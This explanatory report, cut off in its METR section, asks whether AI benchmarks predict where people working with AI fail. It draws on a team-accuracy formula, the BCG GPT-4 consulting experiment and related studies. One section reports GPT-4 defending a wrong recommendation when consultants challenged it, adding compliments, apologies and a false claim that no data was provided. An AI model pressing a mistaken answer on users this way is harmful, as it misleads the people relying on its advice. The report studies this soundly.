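# Whether AI benchmarks predict where people working with AI fail

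## What benchmarks measure and what a working team adds

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring what an AI system can do. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used benchmarks for the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores influence which systems organisations adopt and how regulators assess them.

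In a benchmark test, the AI system works alone. In much professional work, a consultant, programmer, doctor or lawyer uses the system, checks the output and signs the result. The AI-alone score is how often the system succeeds with no person helping or checking. The team result is the accuracy, quality or time that a person achieves with the system. Whether benchmarks predict where people working with AI fail depends on how much one can infer about the team result from the AI-alone score. That depends partly on how designers make the tests.

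### How designers build a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to the problems) and a metric (whether the answer matches the key exactly). For the paper, 29 specialists read and coded 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, which gives a fair picture of how designers usually proceed.

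A benchmark designer first chooses the tasks. Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% relied at least partly on constructed ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Many designers borrow tasks from human exams, which have their own quirks. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score would not predict how a model handles larger ones. People using AI at work aren't given prepared tasks, so they have to decide which part of a job to hand to the system, and may first have to find out what the problem is.

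A benchmark prompt, the text that the model receives, normally contains the whole question and all the answer options, often with an instruction to reply with a single letter. People often type something else. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited people online, gave them MMLU questions and let them consult a chatbot however they liked. Only 34% of the conversations followed the sequence that a benchmark reproduces, in which the person enters the question almost word for word, receives an answer and submits it. When the conversation introduced an error, a common cause was that the person had asked a related but vaguer question that left out something the model needed. Letting the models reply in free text rather than with a single letter reduced the average gap between the AI-alone score and the accuracy of people using the chatbot from 21 percentage points to 10.

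The designer also needs an answer key or, for essays and other open work, a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. A re-examination of MMLU found many mistakes in the keys for some subjects, though 92% to 99% of the sampled questions passed in the subjects that Chang and colleagues chose. The bigger difference from work is that a working person has to judge the output without a key, often against a deadline, and checking takes time from other tasks.

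Scoring is mostly automatic, with software comparing the output to an answer key. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, 17.1% had another language model act as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. Expert review, in which a professional decides whether the work could be used as it stands, costs far more per item. Under exact matching, an answer with one slip that a colleague would fix in a minute gets the same zero as an answer that is wrong throughout. Exact matching also doesn't account for responsibility. A doctor or lawyer who must answer for a mistake may check the output more closely than the task seems to need, or decline to use the tool.

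Last, the designer averages. Each item usually counts the same, so a wrong dose and a misspelt name would cost a model equally. Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and without them a reader cannot tell whether a lead of a point or two is more than luck. (Red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful or faulty behaviour, follows a different logic, since the testers can change their approach until something breaks.)

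### Whether the score measures what its name suggests

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined their phenomenon, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that specialists disagree about the concept or have no clear definition of it. So about two benchmarks in five had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. They also found that 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of their validity, and that 31.2% included a comparison of results with a more realistic setting, which matters most to anyone planning to use the model for work. Reviewers had to use judgement in classifying the papers, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies publish outside conferences.

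In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), the scoring format predicted similarity better than the concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. One possible reason, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a single general ability raises a strong model's scores on every test. Their analysis does not remove this effect. A high reasoning score is still evidence that a model is strong, but it is weaker evidence that the model will reason well in a particular job.

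### What a field experiment measures

In a field experiment, researchers randomly give some workers access to AI, withhold it from the others and compare what the two groups produce on real or realistic work. If workers chose for themselves, those who used the AI might be quicker, more curious or busy with easier assignments than those who didn't, and any of those differences could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Random assignment evens out such differences between the groups on average, including ones that nobody recorded. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can estimate their likely size. A gap in output too large to attribute to chance is then evidence that access to the AI caused it.

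*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a consulting experiment with 758 knowledge workers, in which AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI assistance. Because both experiments tested people working with AI, the participants' half-finished prompts, hurried checks and misplaced trust all affected the results.

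Field experiments are slower and narrower than benchmarks. Each covers one or two AI systems, one kind of worker and a handful of tasks, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. By contrast, Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of processor time for their whole grid of models and benchmarks. Many experiments with people also don't record how the AI would have done by itself, which is what benchmarks measure.

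### A formula for team accuracy

Suppose that the AI is right on a task with probability *a*. The person ends up right with probability *r* when the AI is right, and with probability *w* when the AI is wrong. Team accuracy is then

T = a·r + (1 − a)·w

The formula is true by definition, because the AI is either right or wrong on every task and T adds up the team's successes in the two cases. A benchmark estimates only *a*, while *r* and *w* describe what happens after the AI's output appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which lowers *r*, and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which lowers *w*. A stricter definition limits over-reliance to cases in which the person could have found the error or would have done better alone.

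The following numbers are invented. In the second column, a better model replaces the first, and its users have come to trust it and check its output less.

| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (a) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Person right when AI is right (r) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Person right when AI is wrong (w) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Both right (a·r) | 0.76 | 0.8075 |
| AI wrong, person right ((1 − a)·w) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
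| Team accuracy (T) | 0.86 | 0.8375 |

The model gains five points on the benchmark, but the team loses a little over two. The person could have caught a somewhat smaller share of the AI's errors without harming the team's result, since with the better model T stays above 0.86 as long as *w* stays above 0.35. A team beats its own AI when T − a is positive. This difference equals (1 − a)·w, the AI errors that the person repairs, minus a·(1 − r), the correct answers that the person spoils. The person repairs 10 tasks in 100 and spoils 4 with the first model, but repairs 3 and spoils 4.25 with the better one, so the better model would have done slightly better alone.

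Dell'Acqua's formal model of attention implies that people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can yield a worse combined result. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes another way this can happen. Participants played a game in which they could accept the recommendation of an AI that was initially right 80% of the time, or pay to have the task done perfectly. An update that made the AI more accurate but changed where it made errors lowered team performance, because players had to relearn when to trust it.

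*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured *r* and *w* directly. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. A second group also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with written explanations. In the second group, *r* was higher (77.4% against 67.8%), *w* was lower (35.4% against 43.8%) and team accuracy was higher (66.9% against 61.8%). At *a* = 0.75, a point of *r* adds as much to team accuracy as three points of *w*, so the gain in *r* outweighed the drop in *w*. But the second group was more inclined to agree with the AI and showed no sign of being better at telling good advice from bad.

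That kind of improvement has a limit. Suppose someone facing yes-or-no questions follows the AI with a fixed probability *f*, whether or not it is right. Then *r* = *f* and *w* = 1 − *f*. If the AI is right more than half the time, T grows with *f* and reaches its maximum, *a*, when the person follows every recommendation. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* also concludes that following blindly can raise accuracy, but that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot be expected to add anything to the AI. A reported rise in team accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happened to *w*.

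The values of *r* and *w* in the identity depend on the particular people as well as the model. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using AI; some strong teams ignored good advice and some weak ones accepted bad advice. A benchmark may also give the wrong value for *a*. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts, and picked out over 300 conversations in which a person nevertheless submitted a wrong answer. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. The identity still holds if *a* stands for the model's accuracy in the actual conversation.

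### Time and cost

T counts correct answers but doesn't measure how long the team takes. Two more points of accuracy may not be worth doubling the time, and a team that finishes in half the hours may be better even if it loses a point.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built these costs into a small model. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and doing the task oneself costs a further λ in effort. If *h* is the person's own accuracy, she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least

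h − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never makes mistakes (h = 1), with an effort cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.75. She should therefore accept answers that have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, even though she could have got every one of them right herself. If the penalty rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.95. A low *w* can thus be sensible when the penalty is small and negligent when it is large, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

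The model's imaginary users are perfectly rational and know exactly how reliable each answer is. The researchers also trained AI systems to maximise the team's expected payoff, which often meant giving up some accuracy. Expected payoffs mostly rose, but the payoffs from the resulting decisions often fell, so the work supports the argument better than it supports the training method.

### Two kinds of gain

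The gain over the person is the team's score minus the score of the same kind of person working without AI. The gain over the better partner is the team's score minus the score of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Suppose the person in the invented example gets 70% of the tasks right unaided. With the first model, the team reaches 86%, a gain of 16 points over the person and 6 over the AI, which is the better partner. With the better model, the team reaches 83.75%, which is still a gain of 13.75 points over the person, but the gain over the better partner is −1.25 points.

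Across many experiments, that second pattern is the usual one. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between participants). In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the team did worse than the better partner by 0.35. An earlier review by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. The two reviews share hardly any studies, so their agreement lends the pattern some support. The newer review has weaknesses, however. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only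 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people working alone, so the 0.53 may be too high.

Which gain matters depends on the decision. If a hospital's doctors will make the diagnosis regardless, the gain over the person shows whether the tool helps. A firm that could let the software run unattended, which some laws forbid, also needs the gain over the better partner, because a negative figure means the human check lowers accuracy. Researchers do not always collect both figures. In the used-car experiment everyone received advice, so the gain over the person is unknown, but even the most successful group scored at least 8 points below the better partner.

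### Four meanings of "predict"

People may mean different things when they say that benchmarks do or do not predict performance at work. The most ambitious claim is that a benchmark predicts the average size of the team's gain. Calculating that gain from a score of 80% also requires *r*, *w* and the person's accuracy alone, none of which a benchmark measures. Typical values from past experiments are a poor substitute, since Vaccaro and colleagues attribute over 90% of the variation in their results to real differences between studies.

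A benchmark might still rank models correctly by their usefulness. If *r* and *w* stay the same from one model to the next, T rises by r − w for each unit of *a*, so the model with the higher score produces the better team as long as *r* exceeds *w*. But the gap between the teams is smaller than the gap between the scores. With *r* at 0.95 and *w* at 0.50, a five-point lead on the benchmark becomes a 2.25-point lead in team performance. A modest change in how people check can erase that lead, as it did in the table.

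An average benchmark score doesn't show which tasks a team will fail. Even a list of the items the AI got wrong shows only part of this, because the team fails where the AI errs and the person misses the error. Which tasks those are depends largely on whether the AI and the person have the same weak spots. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments on several kinds of task, in which AI assistance helped less on the one where the AI's errors coincided most with people's own. Two models with equal scores can therefore leave a team with quite different sets of failures.

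Finally, a prediction may be about the kind of failure. The first invented team fails on 14 tasks in 100. On 4 of them the AI is right but the person makes the final answer wrong, and on the other 10 the AI is wrong and the person doesn't correct it. More checking might reduce the 10 but could increase the 4. The content of an error also affects how easily people catch it. Exact matching counts a missing paragraph and a plausible figure with no source as one wrong answer each, but the missing paragraph is easy to see, while several people may handle the figure before anyone looks it up.

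## Consultants given GPT-4 at Boston Consulting Group

In 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, let some of its consultants use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and compared their work with that of colleagues who had no AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and researchers from several universities designed the experiment with the firm. They released a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, that September, and *Organization Science* published a revised version in 2026. The paper introduced the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly among tasks that people find equally hard. The researchers tried GPT-4 on the tasks before any consultant saw them, so this is a rare case where AI working alone can be compared with people using AI on the same work.

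### How the experiment worked

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's individual contributors, the consultants who do the work rather than manage it. They were volunteers, and most were early in their careers. BCG admits around 1% of applicants, so they were not typical office workers. Each took part in only one of two experiments. In one, 385 consultants planned the launch of a shoe, and in the other, 373 analysed a business case about clothing brands.

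Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of individual skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One group continued without AI, another used GPT-4 through a company platform that recorded every prompt and reply, and the third used the same platform after about 30 minutes of training in how to prompt GPT-4, which the paper calls an overview.

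Participation counted towards the consultants' annual bonuses. BCG told supervisors which consultants had finished in the top 20%, and the bottom 5% lost their credit for taking part. Consultants earned nothing extra for working fast, so they had little reason to sacrifice accuracy for speed. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, without mentioning a jagged frontier or describing the tasks in detail. BCG collected the data, and one of the academics, Karim Lakhani, advised the firm on AI strategy.

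### The shoe launch

The consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it to launch in 18 tasks. The tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to employees. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this material. Three business-school students, who did not know which consultants had used AI, graded each answer from 1 to 10.

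The AI users did better on every measure. They completed 91% to 93% of the tasks, compared with 82% for the group without AI, an average increase of 12.2%. They also reached the final question 25.1% sooner. Average quality rose from 4.38 to 5.68 with GPT-4 alone and to 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview, gains of 30% and 34%.

These percentages depend on the grader. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gains were only 17% and 19%. In points, though, those gains (1.22 and 1.35) were close to the gains from the students' grades (1.31 and 1.48). The percentages were smaller because GPT-4 gave the unaided consultants much higher marks. Graders with experience in footwear design found gains of 36% and 39% across the 18 tasks. When design graders rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were only 12% and 14%. The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* had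 put the quality gain at more than 40%. "About a third" is a fair summary of the later figures for overall quality, but it is too high for the creativity of the ideas.

Less skilled consultants seemed to gain most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on the opening task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11% (the 2023 figures were 43% and 17%). These figures compare consultants' scores with AI to their own earlier scores on a different task. Some consultants were in the lower half because they had a bad day and would have improved anyway, and some were in the upper half by luck, so the comparison exaggerates how much more the weaker consultants gained.

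Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) also report, in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, BCG's own account of the experiment, that the consultants who changed GPT-4's draft most tended to get the lowest marks. For each further 10% that an answer diverged from the draft, its quality ranking was about 17 percentile points lower. If the editing caused the fall, consultants using GPT-4 did worse on these tasks than GPT-4 would have done alone, though much better than consultants without it. But weaker writers may have edited more, or people may have edited more when the draft was poor. Graders would have to mark GPT-4's unedited answers alongside the consultants' versions to find out.

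The AI users' ideas were also 41% less varied than the other group's. Benchmarks normally score each answer separately, so they would not show that many people had submitted nearly the same idea. A firm that asks twenty consultants for suggestions to get a range of ideas might care more about variety than about the average score.

### The brand case

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had to pick one brand for the company to invest in to increase its revenue, and defend the choice. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial results. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and anyone who missed those details was likely to pick the wrong brand. BCG uses cases like this in its job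 interviews.

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

About 65% of consultants in the two AI groups combined chose the correct brand, 19 percentage points below the 84.5% in the group without AI. The abstract of the journal version mistakenly says that AI users were "19% less likely" to be correct, but the body of the article gives 19 percentage points, as the 2023 abstract did. Candelon and colleagues report the same drop as about 23%, which is its size relative to 84.5%.

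The trained consultants did worst, although their trainers had shown them GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned them not to rely on it heavily. Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training made them overconfident. The trained consultants also finished about five minutes sooner than the untrained AI users, which would fit with less checking. However, the evidence that training lowered accuracy is weak, because a difference this large between the two AI groups would turn up by chance in 8% or 9% of such experiments even if training had no effect. In the shoe launch, the same kind of training slightly raised the quality of the work.

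Other graders, who did not know which brand was correct, scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. AI users scored 18% to 25% higher, and the advantage held for both right and wrong answers. Without AI, wrong answers averaged 5.3 and right answers 6.0, so the quality of the writing gave a reviewer a slight clue about whether an answer was right. Using AI added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points to a wrong answer, raising the typical score to about 7, higher than that of a typical right answer written without AI. These estimates are rough because they come from only 105 wrong answers, but a manager who judged the recommendations by their prose would probably have approved many of the wrong ones.

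### How many consultants GPT-4 misled

The researchers had made the case hard enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. In the formula for team accuracy, *a* is then zero and the team result is simply *w*, the share of people who are right although the AI is wrong, which here was 65.2%. Judging by the group without AI, about 84.5% of the AI users would have been right on their own. If GPT-4 was always wrong and corrected nobody, the whole drop came from people it misled:

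(84.5 − 65.2) / 84.5 ≈ 0.23

So about 23% of the consultants who would have chosen correctly without GPT-4 chose incorrectly with it. The same calculation gives 16% for the group without training and 29% for the group with training.

Apart from chance differences between the groups, 23% is a minimum, because GPT-4 may also have helped some consultants reach the right answer. Candelon and colleagues point out that one could solve the case by prompting the model to think the problem through more carefully. If GPT-4 helped one in five of the people who would otherwise have failed, it must have misled more than 26% of those who would otherwise have succeeded to produce the same overall drop.

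Most of the consultants who could solve the case alone also solved it with misleading help from GPT-4. They may have found the clue in the interviews, distrusted the answer or barely used the tool. Those who had GPT-4 did far better than GPT-4's first attempt, but scored 19 points lower than consultants working alone.

### Whether a test could have predicted the failure

Much of the published evidence about GPT-4 in 2023 was exam results, including high marks on graduate and professional exams. Readers couldn't have learned from those marks that the brand case was more dangerous than the shoe launch. They might have guessed the opposite, because a case with data and one right answer is more like an exam question than inventing a shoe is. OpenAI had warned of overreliance when it released the model, but consultants can't use a general warning to work out which task to worry about. Benchmarks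 made from business cases, such as BusinessCaseBench, are closer to this kind of work, though an average over many cases would still be a poor guide to any one case.

The researchers adapted the brand case from an existing BCG case and ran several rounds of tests to make sure that GPT-4 could not easily solve it. They tested the shoe tasks in the same way to make sure that GPT-4 handled them well. The consultants then did better with GPT-4 on the shoe tasks and worse with it on the brand case. Testing GPT-4 alone therefore predicted where consultants using it would fail, because the tests used the actual tasks. The tests could not have predicted how many consultants would follow the wrong answer, or that the wrong recommendations would read better than the right ones.

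A working consultant would find this kind of test hard to copy. The researchers knew the correct brand, so they could tell at once that GPT-4 had missed it, but a consultant with a new client doesn't know the right answer in advance. A firm could try the model on old projects whose outcome it knows, but it would have to choose projects that resemble the new one in the respect that matters. In the Kleding case, that was whether the interviews contradicted the impression the spreadsheet gave, which a consultant could learn only by doing the analysis.

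Because the researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would fail, the experiment cannot show how common such tasks are in consulting. GPT-4 might have helped the firm overall if one task in fifty were like it, or hurt the firm if one in three were, and the results fit either possibility. The researchers acknowledge that testing only one task outside the frontier is a limitation.

There is also little evidence that the two kinds of task were equally hard for people. The designers intended them to be similarly complex, but graders scored one on a ten-point scale and the other as right or wrong, so there is no common measure of difficulty. Nobody did both, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who trusted GPT-4 on the shoe tasks would also trust it on the brand case. The evidence that GPT-4's help was uneven is stronger within the brand case, where it improved the writing and worsened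 the analysis in the same document.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* uses "frontier" in two senses. Sometimes the frontier separates tasks that AI can do from tasks it can't, and sometimes it separates tasks where people do better with AI from tasks where they do worse. In the second sense, AI harms work outside the frontier by definition. The experiment avoids this circularity because the researchers classified the tasks by GPT-4's own performance before they measured anyone's work.

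### Why the consultants could not see the boundary

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats the difficulty as one of missing information. In his economic model, users know roughly how good an AI system is on average but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. Tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the correct answers at scattered points on the line and estimates the answers in between. The true answer drifts at random from one point to the next, so an estimate becomes less reliable further from a known point. If the nearest known points lie at distances *u* and *v* on either side of a task, the expected squared error is

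σ² = uv / (u + v)

The error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units wide, and 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units wide. The average error over a whole gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge on which spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

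0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A person who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would accept the bridge based on the engineer's average but reject it based on the walker's. When known points are scattered at random, the gap that contains a user's task is on average twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of pylons makes the bridge safer by shortening its spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Similarly, a better AI model can make fewer errors overall and still be much worse at some tasks than at others.

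Using the AI is worthwhile when σ² is below a threshold, *q*, which is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. Someone who knew σ² for each task would use the AI only where σ² was below *q*, and could benefit even from a model that wasn't worth using everywhere. Gans also finds that people are slow to learn which tasks are safe when tasks differ in many ways at once.

Gans's model is theoretical and was partly motivated by the consulting experiment, so the experiment is not independent evidence for it. The inspection paradox also depends on an evaluator who averages over gaps rather than over tasks. A benchmark that sampled tasks at random from a consultant's real work would not have this bias, but few benchmarks are made that way. In the model, users who can't see the gaps do without the AI if they find the average risk too high, but at BCG nearly all the consultants who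 had GPT-4 used it, and many trusted it too much. The model explains why they could not tell where GPT-4 would fail, but not why they expected it to be right there.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied those expectations. They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two sets of benchmarks, and called the way people revised their estimates the human generalisation function. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to. They could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's beliefs.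 People were more likely to revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

People who see an AI do one task judge what else it can do roughly as they would with a person, and they are sometimes badly wrong. Participants who saw the model Llama-2 work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. Llama-2 also solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed a nearly identical one.

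This habit can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not easier single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model give it only arithmetic and get only correct answers. Users of the stronger model see it do advanced calculus and assume it can do all mathematics. If they ask it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, a third of its answers are wrong. Yet the stronger model is at least as good on every question, so no fixed benchmark could rank it lower.

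To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well their successes and failures matched people's expectations. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will be right, the score for one question is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. A larger α represents higher stakes, because misplaced confidence then lowers the score more. GPT-4 had the best average score for a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, but the worst for a user who relies on it only when 99% sure it is right.

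That reversal is small and may be due to chance. The eight scores in the high-stakes setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a small language model that they had trained on the survey. The level of the scores is more informative than their ranking. At such high stakes, almost the whole score comes from the questions the model gets wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people gave the model about a 62% chance of being right on those questions. The figure was nearly the same for all eight models, which means people failed to anticipate the errors of weak and strong models alike.

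Similarly, the consultants could watch GPT-4 summarise documents, compare figures and write well, and a person who did all that would probably also have noticed the clue in the interviews. The trained group had also practised with GPT-4 on the opening task, a very similar case about the company's sales channels, and any success there may have raised their confidence. This explanation is an inference, since Vafa and colleagues studied short questions and people who saw only one previous answer, whereas the consultants exchanged many messages with the model.

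### When consultants questioned the answer

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues, who examined the brand-case chats of 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4 to check its recommendation. GPT-4 usually kept the recommendation and added arguments for it. Its early replies contained more statistics. When the consultants pressed further, the replies contained apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, and later a wider mix of arguments. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and wrote that the consultant seemed not to have provided any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

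Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants in the study as 244, the same number who had GPT-4 in the brand case. The 72 therefore seem to be the roughly three in ten AI users who tried to check the answer in the chat. The others may have checked it against the interview notes, which the records would not show.

Words like "persuasion" and "manipulating" suggest intent, and the chat records are poor evidence of that. If GPT-4 had missed the clue in the interviews, it would also leave the clue out when asked to justify its choice, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Candelon and colleagues note that GPT-4 generated its reasons after its recommendation, so the recommendation was not based on them, but many participants said they found the reasons very convincing.

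The records also don't show how much GPT-4's replies contributed to the wrong answers. Consultants who challenged GPT-4 probably differed from those who didn't, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't isolate the effect of the replies. An experiment could randomize whether the replies to a challenge are neutral or insistent. Most benchmarks don't test how a model responds to challenges because they stop at its first answer. Testers could add a challenge after each answer, but they would have to challenge correct answers as well as wrong ones, since a model that always gave way would abandon its good advice too. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat, which consultants in the brand case could have done by reading the interview notes.

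### Effects that depended on the worker

Skill protected the consultants only partly. Candelon and colleagues report that those who had ranked highest on the opening task still did 17% worse on the brand case with GPT-4, compared with 23% for all consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* summarises two other field studies in which the effect of AI varied much more between workers, and in opposite directions.

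Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who used a generative AI assistant. The less skilled agents became more productive, while the most skilled hardly changed. Otis and colleagues gave AI-generated advice to owners of small businesses in Kenya and found no effect overall. The stronger entrepreneurs benefited, but this was offset by the weaker ones, who tended to do worse when they followed the advice.

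The type of work may explain the contrast. A support agent can often send a good suggestion to the customer almost unchanged, so agents whose own answers are weak have the most to gain. A business owner given advice has to decide which suggestions suit the business and how to carry them out, and an owner who is already struggling may choose badly. The two studies also differed in the AI system, the country and the measure of success, so comparing them can't prove this explanation.

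The Kenyan result is the bigger problem for prediction, because a benchmark would give the AI adviser a single score even though some users did better with it and others did worse. The result is also evidence against the common conclusion that AI helps the least skilled people most. The less skilled consultants did gain the most in the shoe launch task, but they had passed one of the most selective hiring processes in business.

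### BCG's second experiment and newer models

*GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) describes another large BCG experiment, which tested whether AI lets people do work they have not learned to do. In it, 480 consultants each completed two of three short data-science tasks, which included writing code to clean and combine datasets (BCG, 2024). Half of them had AI, and the firm's data scientists provided the benchmark. On the coding task, the consultants with AI reached 86% of the data scientists' score, 49 percentage points more than those without it. One would expect a large gain when people can hardly do the task alone, but people who can't write the code are also badly placed to notice what is wrong with it.

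The second experiment used different tasks and addressed a different question, so it doesn't repeat the first. The brand-case results apply to GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, and AI models have improved greatly since. A current model might well choose the right brand at the first attempt, and the 2026 article says that a new release can bring any given task inside the frontier. To repeat the experiment with a current model, researchers would first have to test the model alone on the case and, if it passed, find another case that it failed.

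People may still have trouble catching AI errors after models stop making any particular one, since participants in the used-car experiment missed many errors even with advice from a much newer model.

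## Software developers working on their own projects

The researchers at BCG could test GPT-4 on the exact task that consultants would later do, but published benchmarks seldom match a job so closely. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed experienced programmers working on their own projects with and without AI. The leading models scored well on the best-known software benchmark, yet the programmers took longer with AI. That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's later data are weak but suggest that AI saved time.

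### How SWE-bench Verified works

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it there in an issue. A programmer then changes the code and submits the change as a pull request. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, reviews the pull request and either merges it into the project or asks for corrections. Many pull requests contain unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the code and check the result.

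Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue that a programmer has already resolved. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. Software then runs the unit tests from the programmer's pull request, which the AI system has not seen. The system passes if those tests succeed and the features that worked before still work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller version whose tasks people had checked. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes this version as having 500 tasks from 12 projects written in Python.

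The tasks are more realistic than most benchmark questions, but the scoring is automatic. A maintainer reviewing the same code change would also check whether others can understand it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it includes documentation and tests.

According to METR, the best models at the time of the trial could on their own resolve 40% to 52% of these issues. A developer who could hand over nearly half of such tasks might reasonably expect to save time. These scores were one reason the trial's result surprised METR's researchers.

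### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The 16 developers had worked on their repositories for an average of five years. The repositories averaged about ten years old and more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, split up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each issue.

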